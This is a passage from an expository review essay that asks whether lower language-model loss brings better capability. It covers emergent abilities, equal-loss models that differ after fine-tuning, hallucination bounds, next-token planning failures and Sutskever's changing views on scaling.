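Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call this regularity the "perplexity-capability correspondence" and rely on it to run experiments on small models. If equal loss means equal ability when the data is fixed, a researcher can compare two designs by their loss alone, even in models too small to do anything useful. They used this approach to study where a transformer should rescale its internal values, and found that one arrangement works better as models grow. In models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, trying 4 or 16 combinations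 of training settings at each size gave no usable scaling law, while trying 256 gave an accurate one. These experiments show how the correspondence could be used, but they are a weak test of it because the method assumes that it holds.

Qin and colleagues did test it, with the models they had trained on new, repeated and paraphrased text. They plotted each model's bits per byte on unseen text against its average accuracy on five benchmarks, including reading comprehension and common-sense questions. All the runs fell on a single curve. On harder problems, such as mathematics questions, accuracy was close to chance, but the models' loss on the correct answers also fell on a single curve. The paraphrases are the most interesting case because they change the training text itself, though they keep most of the original documents' content. The largest model had only 600 million parameters, so the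 result is weak evidence about frontier models.

### Individual tasks are less predictable

Average benchmark scores can track loss even when scores on many individual tasks do not. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) found a law relating loss to average performance, and left predicting individual tasks to future work. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined the 46 tasks in that study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and fell, fluctuated too much to predict, showed no trend, or stayed flat before rising steeply.

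The same task could give different results in two sets of experiments. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in the 2024 study but improved steadily for another group, which used more answer options per question. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, that group found no trend, apparently because its models' losses were too close together.

The choice of text for measuring loss can also reverse a comparison. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large collection. At a given loss on web pages, the RedPajama models were better at answering questions about conversations, but at a given loss on computer code, the C4 models were better. We would expect this if each collection has its own curve.

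Some of the irregularity is probably noise. On a benchmark with 200 yes-or-no questions, the score of a model near chance has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so two models whose true abilities differ by 2 points will often be ranked in the wrong order. Averaging over dozens of tasks removes much of this noise, which helps explain why average scores follow loss so much better than individual ones. But it also hides any tasks on which better predictors perform worse. The figure of 39 percent comes from one set of models and benchmarks, so it shouldn't be read as the share of all tasks that scale predictably. Still, it shows that forecasters can infer little about any particular ability from a good fit for the average.

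### Sudden gains in ability

Scores are especially hard to forecast on tasks where they stay flat and then jump. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On a test of simple arithmetic, including three-digit addition, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when scores rose sharply. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 and Chinchilla never beat chance, but PaLM, a Google model, did at 540 billion parameters.

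In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that sudden jumps in benchmark scores come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a ten-token answer counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 50 percent of the time gives a correct answer about 0.1 percent of the time. At 80 percent per token it succeeds 11 percent of the time, and at 95 percent it succeeds 60 percent of the time. Steady progress on each token therefore looks like a sudden gain on the task.

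Wei and colleagues had already found some support for this explanation. On six tasks, the loss on correct answers improved even among small models whose scores were still near chance. The researchers didn't think this fully explained the sudden gains, because they also occur on multiple-choice tests, where a model doesn't have to produce a long answer without mistakes.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted ability against loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks throughout training. Models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same scores, which agrees with the later work on fixed data. On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved smoothly from the start.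 On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematics problems in English and Chinese, models of every size scored at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2.

To check whether the scoring caused this, Du and colleagues repeated the exam tests with two measures that change gradually. The probability the model gave to the correct option also stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options (lower is better), began to improve earlier, but this can happen without any knowledge of the subject. With four options, a model that gives 70 percent to one at random and 10 percent to each of the others has an average Brier score of 1.02. If it learns to give each option 25 percent, the score falls to 0.75. While the loss was above that level of about 2.2, the models did no better than 0.75, so they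 may only have become less confident in their guesses.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues, by contrast, found a smooth curve even on a set of science questions where Mamba models never beat chance. The loss can fall while accuracy stays at chance because they measured the loss only on the correct answer. If a model learns the style of exam answers, for example, the probability it gives each of the four options might rise from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. Its loss on the correct answer would fall by 3.3 bits, but it would still pick the correct option no more often than chance. A falling loss on correct answers is therefore weaker evidence of ability than a rising score.

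Du and colleagues make a strong case that scoring doesn't explain every sudden gain. Their results fit the falling-loss claim, since models with lower loss did better. But the results also limit what anyone can forecast from that claim, because exam performance showed no sign at losses above 2.2 that it would start to improve there. The 2.2 figure applies only to their training text and their way of splitting it into tokens, and they caution that there may be no further thresholds at lower losses.

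### Measuring a whole system in bits

All of these studies measure the compression of a model by itself, while many people now use models as agents that can search, run programs and check their work. In June 2026, Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, proposed measuring the whole system in bits. A sender and receiver share the same system, including its tools, along with the statement of the task. The system's "agentic codelength" is the average number of bits the sender must transmit for the receiver to reconstruct the answer. For tasks with many acceptable answers, the receiver only has to produce one of them. The value of a tool g is the number of bits it saves:

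Δ(g) = average code length without g − average code length with g

Qin and Zhang tried this in five small sets of experiments, including one on 6,005 moves from 100 online chess games. Encoding the moves as ordinary text with a language model took an average of 9.83 bits per move. They then used a program to list the legal moves in each position, removed the probability the model had given to anything else, and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. This lowered the average by 3.28 bits, to 6.55.

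The saving on each move is minus the logarithm of the total probability the model gave to legal moves. An average saving of 3.28 bits means that this total was typically about 10 percent, so the tool helped here mainly because the model had learned little about the rules. A model that had already learned the rules would gain almost nothing from it. Even with the tool, the system needed more bits per move than the roughly 5 it takes to choose at random among the 30 to 40 legal moves in a typical chess position.

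Counting bits can show progress that success rates miss. If a tool raises the chance of a correct answer from 2^(−100) to 2^(−10), the system will still fail almost every time, but the code for the answer gets 90 bits shorter. However, the message doesn't include the size of the tools, so a system with the answers stored in a database could need almost no bits. Qin and Zhang describe their experiments as exploratory. They haven't compared code lengths with benchmark scores across many systems, as the 2024 study did for models, so it is still untested whether the number of bits an agent needs tracks how capable it is.

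## When lower loss does not bring better ability

Average benchmark scores follow loss closely across many models, but some models are more capable than others with equal or lower loss. One reason, from the work on epiplexity, is that models trained on different data can reach the same loss after learning very different amounts. Models trained on the same data can also differ in ability, because many parameter settings give almost the same predictions, and some of those settings are easier to adapt to a new task.

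### Equal loss, different parameters

Hong Liu and colleagues showed in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) that models with the same pre-training loss can differ in downstream performance. They used simplified datasets on which a model can reach the lowest possible loss. Among models that reached it, downstream performance still varied with how long training continued after the loss stopped falling, the size of the model, and the training algorithm. The better models tended to be in flatter regions of the loss landscape, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss.

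One measure of flatness is the trace of the Hessian, Tr(H), which adds up the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each parameter. Near a minimum, adding independent random noise with variance σ² to every parameter raises the loss on average by about

½ σ² Tr(H)

Suppose two models both have a loss of 3, but one has a trace of 1,000 and the other 10,000. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 raises the flatter model's loss by 0.05 and the sharper model's by 0.5.

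Each training step uses a small random batch of data, so the steps are noisy. Liu and colleagues proved that this noise moves a language model towards flatter solutions among those with the lowest loss. They also proved, but only for a simple artificial language, that the flattest solution works best on new tasks.

### Longer pretraining

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer et al., 2025) reports a more practical problem. It compares versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, after further training to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2 percent worse on several benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Springer and colleagues attribute this to growing sensitivity, meaning that after longer pretraining, a change to the parameters does more damage to what the model has already learned.

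Longer training helped in Liu's 2022 experiments but hurt in the OLMo-1B experiments. The results are compatible because Liu's models had already reached the lowest possible loss, while OLMo-1B was still getting better at predicting real text.

Longer pretraining can also make models of brain signals less accurate. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) describes networks that learn from EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity at the scalp, by predicting codes for hidden parts of the signal. The researchers then trained each network further on 23 classification tasks, such as identifying sleep stages. For a network with 46 million parameters, the pretraining loss fell from 6.214 to 6.079 over the last 20 of 50 passes through the data, but average accuracy after further training fell from 59.05 to 57.07 percent.

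The researchers chose the 59.05 percent version because it scored best on these same tasks, so luck probably exaggerates the decline. But another network also lost about two points, and its scores fell on 16 of the 23 tasks. A smaller network got worse even when the researchers kept its parameters fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its output. Its accuracy fell from 52.98 to 51.71 percent while its loss fell from 8.322 to 7.949. Sensitivity to further training can't explain the drop in accuracy, so the useful information must have become harder for a linear classifier to extract.

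Some of the fall in loss may come from memorization, since the networks trained on the same recordings dozens of times. The result is therefore a poor guide to language models that train on most of their text only once or a few times.

### The best setting for loss and the best for learning

Weight decay is a training setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. After the usual update, training subtracts γλθ from each parameter θ, where γ is the learning rate (which controls the size of each step) and λ is the strength of the decay. With a learning rate of 0.0004 and the common default of λ = 0.1, the decay shrinks each parameter by 0.004 percent per step.

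In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models that differed only in weight decay (λ) and fine-tuned them on 12 tasks. The last column of the table gives the best λ for the six tasks that required step-by-step reasoning.

| Model design and parameters | Training tokens per parameter | λ with lowest loss | λ with best scores after fine-tuning |
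|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The last model is the clearest case. Its loss was 2.609 with λ = 0.1, 2.621 with λ = 0.3 and 2.706 with λ = 1.0, yet both of the higher-loss versions did noticeably better after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the three versions averaged 61, 60 and 56 percent accuracy on five tests of language understanding and common sense, which is the order their losses would suggest. The loss therefore predicted how well the base models performed, but not how well they would perform after fine-tuning. Studies that test only base models, including the one that found a straight-line relationship across 31 of them, can't detect this difference.

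Since nothing else varied, weight decay must have caused the improvement, but it's less clear how. With stronger decay, linear probes could read the topic and sentiment of a text more accurately from the activations, so fine-tuning may have had less left to do. The matrices that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on had lower rank, meaning they combined fewer independent patterns. The models also overfitted their training text less. Han and colleagues point out that they can't separate these three effects and that the evidence is only correlational.

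### Deep networks and wide networks

Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, compared two networks with 3 billion parameters each, one with 512 narrow layers and one with 128 layers that were twice as wide. After training on the same 250 billion tokens, the wide network had a clearly lower training loss, but the two averaged almost the same score on 14 benchmarks, 52.2 for the wide network and 52.3 for the deep one.

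The deep network did better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (38.1 against 35.3), and on the MMLU exam questions (52.9 against 51.5). The wide network did better at predicting the last word of a passage (68.3 against 67.0) and at choosing the most likely continuation of a text (65.9 against 64.9). A plausible explanation is that a network works through its layers in order, so a deeper one can carry out more successive steps before predicting each token. The extra steps help with calculations, but few tokens in ordinary text require them, so they do little to lower the average loss. An exception to the pattern is that the wide network also did better on one of the two coding tests.

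The comparison has a serious weakness: the deep network was trained at twice the wide network's learning rate. When Chen and Wei trained it at the wide network's rate, it averaged 49.4 and scored 31.1 on GSM8K, both well below the wide network's scores. A fairer comparison kept depth and learning rate the same but changed how signals pass from layer to layer. The standard design had a slightly lower training loss than the modified design, but its average score was also lower, at 49.5 compared with 50.5.

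### Molecules written as text

Chemical language models learn from molecules written as strings of symbols. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained such models to fill in hidden symbols and tested them on 36 tasks, including predicting quantum-chemical properties and activity against HIV. The loss on new molecules fell whenever they increased the model's size, the amount of data or the length of training, but performance on the tasks improved less reliably.

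| Increased | Range | Effect on the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.06 to 204 million parameters | Mostly better |
| Data | 0.7 to 42.4 billion tokens | Usually better up to 2.7 billion, then little gain or a decline |
| Length of training | Up to four passes through the data | Early levelling off after fine-tuning, usually a decline without it |

The last row comes from a model with about 5 million parameters. On 26 of the 36 tasks, a linear predictor that used the model's output tended to get worse as the loss fell. Average performance peaked before the model finished its first pass through the data, so training repeatedly on the same data can't be the whole explanation, though it might be for the brain signals.

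The models also got better at filling in hidden symbols in the test molecules, so the problem was not simply that those molecules were too unfamiliar. A more likely reason is that a string records which atoms a molecule contains and how they are joined, but not what the molecule does. A model can therefore fill in the symbols better without learning anything about HIV. Human writing, by contrast, includes chemists' papers about what molecules do, and predicting those papers requires some of that knowledge. The result is weak evidence against the sufficiency argument, because that argument concerns human-generated data.

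Sagawa and Kojima also tested whether flatness predicted performance better than loss did. Tr(H) fell fairly steadily during pretraining, while performance levelled off or fluctuated, so flatness was no more reliable than loss. Flatness therefore can't replace loss as a general measure. This doesn't contradict the 2022 result, which compared models that had all reached the lowest possible loss.

### The cost of bringing out an ability

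A base model's ability after post-training depends on what it has learned and on how much more it needs before people can use it. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure that extra amount in bits. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with parameters θ, they define

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

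This is close to Kolmogorov complexity, except that the model doesn't count toward the program's length, and the program has to reach a certain score instead of reproducing a string exactly. Nobody can calculate the minimum length, so the researchers looked for short programs of three kinds. One adds a prompt to each question, one contains examples for further training the model, and one contains a small set of extra parameters. They compressed the prompts and examples with arithmetic coding, using the model's own predictions. Every result is an upper bound, since a shorter program might exist.

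Some abilities needed very little added information to bring out. The three base models tested solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of the GSM8K problems without help. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, the size of a short paragraph of plain text) raised the score of Olmo3-32B, the largest of the three, to 72.2 percent. A program that small could hardly contain a general method for solving mathematics problems, so most of the ability must have come from the model.

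Reaching a model's best score took far more bits. Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score of 67.6 percent. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, kept improving up to about 50 billion bits, roughly enough to store all its parameters at 2 bytes each. For the post-trained versions of both models, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little further difference. Part of this reduction is specific to the tests, because both models' post-training included GSM8K training data.

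These bit counts help separate the usability step from the earlier ones. Suppose two models have the same loss and can both reach 70 percent on a task, but one needs 5,000 bits and the other 5 million. A short prompt is enough to make the first useful, while the second needs substantial further training. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues didn't compare models with matched losses, so how often this happens is unknown.

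### Predicting the result of post-training

Post-training is expensive, so developers want to know in advance which base model will benefit most from it. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that base models' scores on exams such as MMLU were only weakly correlated with how well their post-trained versions answered open-ended health questions.

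Asking base models to recognize good answers gave better predictions of how well they would perform after post-training. For each question, one AI model wrote two answers of similar length, one that met every requirement on a list and one that broke between one and five of them. A second AI model checked both answers, and the base model then had to say which was better. Across base models with between 4 billion and a trillion parameters, accuracy on this test correlated above 0.90 with the post-trained versions' scores on open-ended tasks.

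Larger models tend to do well on both measures, which probably explains some of the correlation. But size can't explain why Qwen3-4B chose the better health answer 53.9 percent of the time, while the older and larger Qwen2.5-7B did so only 40.7 percent of the time. Qwen3-4B also did better on health questions after both models received the same reinforcement learning. Since 40.7 percent is worse than guessing, the test may partly measure whether a base model can give a usable answer at all. Li and colleagues compared their test with exam scores but not with loss, and the reinforcement learning experiment involved only three models.

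Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, took a broader view, using scores from thousands of models on six benchmarks. For each amount of pretraining computation, they estimated the score that 98 percent of post-trained models fall below. They fitted

q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + bz)))

where z is the base-10 logarithm of the computation and the other letters are constants. This estimate of what post-training can achieve rose consistently with computation, while base models' own scores often dipped as computation increased.

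Part of the contrast comes from the method. The curve summarizes the best of many post-trained models, so individual failures have little effect on it, and the formula doesn't allow it to fall. A better test is whether a curve fitted to earlier models holds for later ones. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. On difficult mathematics problems, later models exceeded the curve more often than predicted, so the same amount of computation produced more ability as methods improved.

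Post-training also matters more for some abilities than others. Base models were already close to the curve on a test of professional and academic knowledge, but far below it on mathematics and following instructions. A poor score from a base model is therefore much weaker evidence that it lacks mathematical ability than that it lacks factual knowledge.

### How much the exceptions matter

Most of these deviations are small compared with the differences that loss predicts well. The declines from longer training were around 2 points. In the two comparisons where Chen and Wei reported that the network with the higher loss did better, its average score was only 0.1 points and 1 point higher. In the study of 31 base models, a typical model was about 3 points off the line. By contrast, Chen and Wei found that increasing the standard design from 64 to 1,024 layers, which made the model much larger,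 raised its average score from 37.9 to 57.9. Loss is still a good way to tell a weak model from a strong one, but developers often use it to choose between similar models, which it does poorly.

How the loss is lowered also seems to matter. In both chemistry and brain signals, larger models usually did better after further training, even though longer pretraining could make them worse. Increasing the brain-signal networks from 6 million to 369 million parameters raised average accuracy by 1.6 to 2.7 points. These results support the claim that lower loss brings better ability more strongly when the loss falls because the model is larger than when it falls because the same model was trained for longer.

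The exceptions may shrink with scale, but this is uncertain. In the model with 4 billion parameters, the weight-decay setting that gave the lowest loss also gave the best results after adaptation, but Han and colleagues tried only three settings at that size. They suggest that in very large models, or those trained for very long, the benefit of a lower loss may outweigh the benefit of being easier to adapt. Zhang and colleagues found that the best post-trained scores keep rising with computation, which fits this suggestion, but they didn't vary one training choice at a time. Testing it would require repeating the weight-decay experiment on much larger models, with enough settings to tell whether the best setting for loss still differs from the best one for adaptation.

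## From predicting text to performing tasks

In 2017, Alec Radford of OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. As The New Atlantis recounts, it also became unusually good at judging whether a review was favourable, though nobody had trained it to do so, because angry reviewers go on to write different things from happy ones. The usability step worked here as its supporters hope. That step is harder when the task is to produce text, because people then use the predictions themselves, which are guesses about what somebody would write, not about what is true or useful.

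### The likeliest answer and the best one

Suppose that 70 percent of the people who answer some question online repeat the same misconception. A perfect predictor gives the misconception a probability of 0.7. A program that samples from the predictor repeats it 70 percent of the time, and one that always takes the most likely answer repeats it every time. Lowering the loss doesn't prevent this, because a perfect predictor already has the lowest possible loss. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that base models reproduce factual errors from their training text, and that post-training removes some of them, such as common misconceptions.

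Mistakes that people don't share are less of a problem. If 40 out of 100 people answer correctly and the other 60 each make a different mistake, the most likely answer is right even though most people are wrong.

Sutskever would reply that the prompt can ask for an expert's answer. In the earlier forum example, a sentence typical of experts raised the probability of the right answer from 60 to 83 percent. This works well when the training text includes writing by experts and reliable signs of who they are. But advertisements for quack cures also cite experts, so the word "expert" in a prompt helps only to the extent that similar training text tended to be right.

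*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) uses a card game to show that even a perfectly reliable label has limits. A player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. The best strategy is to pick three diamonds, which always wins. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses.

Now suppose we train a predictor on players who pick at random, and use it to predict what winners do. A random player who opens with a diamond wins only a quarter of the time, because two more diamonds have to follow. Two thirds of winners therefore opened with a heart. An agent that follows the predictions for winners also opens with a heart two thirds of the time, and wins 2/3 of its games. That is better than the random players, who win 3/8, but well short of winning every game.

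The predictor is accurate about its data, but it predicts that anyone who opens with a diamond will continue at random, whereas the agent would pick two more diamonds. Douglas and colleagues prove that the problem goes away if the predictor trains repeatedly on the agent's own games. In this game, each round of retraining doubles the odds of opening with a diamond, so the agent's share of wins rises from 2/3 to 3/4, then 5/6, then 9/10. Predicting a winner's moves produces better play than copying the average player, but the rest of the improvement comes from practice. The same could be true of Sutskever's imaginary genius, whose best moves may be ones that ordinary people start but fail to follow up.

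### Facts that appear only once

A predictor can also state falsehoods when its training text contains none. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proved an early version of this result, and Kalai and colleagues extended it to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". A model is calibrated if things it gives a 30 percent probability happen 30 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

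The theorem concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, all correct, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. According to an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of statements about people who appear once roughly equals the chance that the next statement will be about someone who hasn't appeared at all. So about a fifth of new birthday statements would be about people whose birthday the model has never seen.

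The model could output "I don't know", but people who write about a birthday usually give a date, and training rewards the model for predicting what they write. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, its loss is 8.5 bits. If it gave "I don't know" a probability of 99 percent, its loss would be 6.6 bits higher whenever the text gave a date. So it learns to give a date, even though that date is almost always wrong.

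Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99 percent,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question gets an answer only once, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to its more confident answers (those with probability above 1/m) and how often those answers occur. In the example, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, so a calibrated model gets at least 18 percent of birthdays wrong. With only 10,000 examples, the third term would be 0.9, making the bound negative and therefore uninformative.

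Low loss tends to make δ small, because if the model gave its confident answers too much or too little probability overall, rescaling those probabilities would lower the loss. GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but reinforcement learning made it less so.

The bound doesn't apply to every possible system. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise says "I don't know" makes no such errors, but it isn't calibrated in this sense. The bound is also consistent with the perfect-predictor claim. A model that matched the distribution of error-free text exactly would make no errors, though Kalai and colleagues point out that it would need a prohibitive amount of data. The bound does weaken the pretraining-only claim, but only to a limited extent, because people don't know strangers' birthdays either, although the base model lacks their habit of admitting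 it.

Post-training could teach models to admit when they don't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than one that admits ignorance. They suggest stating a penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, guessing raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 90 percent sure.

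### A path that training fails to teach

During training, a language model predicts each token from the correct preceding text, a procedure known as teacher forcing. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan show that this can prevent a model from learning to plan.

The task is to find a path through a graph, which is a set of points joined by one-way links. Suppose the links are 5→12, 12→31, 31→8, 5→40, 40→7 and 7→26. The model receives them in random order and has to write the path from 5 to 26, which is 5, 40, 7, 26. The only choice is whether to go to 12 or 40 first. Working backwards from 26 shows that it should be 40, because only 7 links to 26 and only 40 links to 7.

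During training, though, the model has already been given "5, 40" when it predicts the 7, so it only needs to find the link that starts at 40. It can predict the 26 in the same way. Once it has learned this shortcut, it can learn to work backwards only from predicting the first choice. That prediction provides very little guidance, because a method that gets all but one of the backward steps right still predicts no better than a coin flip. If the path has five steps and there are ten possible ways to carry out each, there are 100,000 combinations, and perhaps only one of them lowers the loss.

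Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two transformers and a Mamba model on 200,000 of these graphs until the models fitted the training examples perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models did no better than choosing a path at random, which is right half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five. When given a wrong first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, as they would if they had learned the shortcut. But when the answers ran from the goal back to the start, even small models trained from scratch learned the task.

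Strictly, this is a failure of the attainment step, since the models never learned to predict the first choice. It barely raises the average loss. On a graph with two paths of ten steps, guessing the first step adds 1 bit of loss, or 0.1 bits per number, and the model predicts everything else perfectly. LeCun argues that small errors build up as a model writes, but this is a separate failure, because the model goes wrong at the first choice.

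It is uncertain how often this happens with ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that it affects stories whose authors decided on the backstory before writing the opening, but they didn't test this. *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025) calls the path task an extreme case. Researchers have since solved the task in several ways. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) kept teacher forcing but inserted later points on the path into the training examples as subgoals. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* trained a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token, and the network solved close to 100 percent of the graphs. Some large models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Ling-V2, already learn to predict several tokens ahead, according to *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025).

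The result is therefore evidence against training only by next-token prediction on finished answers, and much weaker evidence against prediction in general. Most published solutions leave out the intermediate steps, but text that includes them may avoid the problem, since a model that first writes out "only 7 leads to 26" has little left to work out when it reaches the first step. Bachmann and Nagarajan say their result is compatible with theoretical work showing that such intermediate steps can make otherwise unlearnable tasks learnable.

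### Guesses that turn into evidence

More data and better training could in principle overcome both of these problems, but a third would affect even a perfect predictor. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert is told which box holds the prize and always opens that box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert was told.

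The model predicts as well as anyone could. It gives each box a probability of 1/2, and once the expert opens a box, it correctly predicts a prize. When the model chooses instead, it picks a box at random, so the real chance of a prize is 1/2. But it predicts a prize with certainty, because it treats its own choice as if the expert had made it.

The mistake is to treat the choice as evidence about where the prize was. Write θ for the prize's location and a for the chosen box. When the expert chooses, a reveals θ. When the model chooses without knowing θ, its beliefs about θ should stay as they were, so

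P(prize | do(a)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = 1/2

where the sum runs over the two locations and "do" marks an action the model took itself. Working this out requires knowing what caused what, which the records alone may not show.

In an example from Douglas and colleagues, someone asks a language model who wrote a certain research paper, and the model guesses "Maxwell" with low confidence. That guess is now part of the text the model continues from. In the training data, people who named a paper's author had usually looked at the paper, so the model becomes more confident in its guess and builds on it. A larger model trained on more of the same text would do this too, because it would have correctly learned how people's statements relate to the facts. The problem disappears if the prompt includes the missing information, such as the paper's title page.

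Training a model on its own outputs also helps, because a model whose guesses repeatedly turn out wrong learns not to treat them as evidence. Douglas and colleagues demonstrated this only with small models playing simple games, but they point out that the usual methods of turning base models into assistants include such training. Because a model can't learn how reliable its own guesses are from text that people wrote, post-training has a larger role than Sutskever described to Huang in 2023, when he said that it specifies how a network should behave and teaches it nothing new.

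### Sutskever's view in 2023 and in 2025

Sutskever's argument about the imaginary genius assumed that a predictor could apply what it learned from ordinary people to a case nobody had written about. In November 2025, he told Patel that models generalize far worse than people. He gave the everyday example of a user who asks a model to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug, and when the user points it out, the model brings back the first. Sutskever compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while another practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career.

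He suggested two reasons why models do better on tests than in practice. Reinforcement learning might make them too single-minded, or developers might design its exercises with the benchmarks in mind. Neither is a fault of prediction. But he also said that a 15-year-old has seen only a tiny fraction of a model's pretraining data and knows much less, yet understands it more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make. He expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out". The Decoder reports that he later clarified that scaling would continue to bring improvements but that something important would still be missing.

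This is less of a reversal than it sounds. In 2023, he already thought there was a small chance that language models would disappoint by 2030, and he told Patel that if they did, the reason would be unreliability. He had never claimed that pretraining was enough, either. His confidence in extrapolation seems to have changed, and his reply about the genius depended on it. He gave no measurements, and he runs Safe Superintelligence, which is betting on a different technical approach. His opinion is worth taking seriously because he once argued the other side, but it doesn't test the argument.

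### What the systems of 2026 can show

A year later, current methods were still producing progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and has helped to solve long-standing open problems. It attributes the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. The results are therefore hard to use as evidence about prediction, because the later training or the model's tools may have supplied what pretraining did not.

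Poor results are just as hard to interpret. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmarks. A month earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had reported that the best models at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. The tasks included graphic design and planning research projects, and the models had to gather the context themselves. The scores don't show whether the shortfall comes from pretraining, reinforcement learning or how the models use tools.

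Epoch AI's tests with the board game *Earthborne Rangers* also bear on Sutskever's complaint about learning. In early tests, models hardly improved with repeated play and stayed well below an expert. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, the best models have averaged above the median human, but a higher average doesn't show that they improve with practice.

Prediction still matters because, for most tasks that involve language, pretraining makes the first successes in reinforcement learning likely enough to find. Sutskever explained to Patel that in the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing until it has finished an attempt and received a score. If a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, 10,000 attempts yield about ten successes to learn from. If it succeeds once in a billion, 10,000 attempts almost certainly yield none. A network with random parameters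 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would produce one particular 20-token answer about once in 10^94 attempts. AlphaZero could learn without human data because even random chess moves sometimes win a game.

This also means that there may be no good way to say what share of an ability comes from each kind of training, because the two multiply each other's effects. Comparing the amount of computation used for each doesn't settle the question either. Sutskever said that companies now use more computation for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, but he was going by what people say on Twitter.

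Some experiments separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training, mostly in older or smaller models. GPT-4's first round of human feedback and the very short programs of Vergara-Browne and colleagues both seem mostly to have brought out abilities the models already had from pretraining. Neither result shows what long reinforcement learning adds to a frontier model. To measure that, researchers could save copies of one model at several points in pretraining, give each copy the same reinforcement learning, and test them all on tasks unlike those in either kind of training. If the later copies gained much more from the reinforcement learning, that would be good evidence that better prediction makes a model better at learning new tasks.

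## Intelligence as compression and intelligence as efficient learning

Whether good prediction amounts to intelligence depends partly on what intelligence means. Some researchers have proposed measuring it by how well a system compresses data. Others judge it by how efficiently a system learns. By that standard, a model that needed trillions of words of training may not be very intelligent, even if it is capable.

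### Tests based on compression

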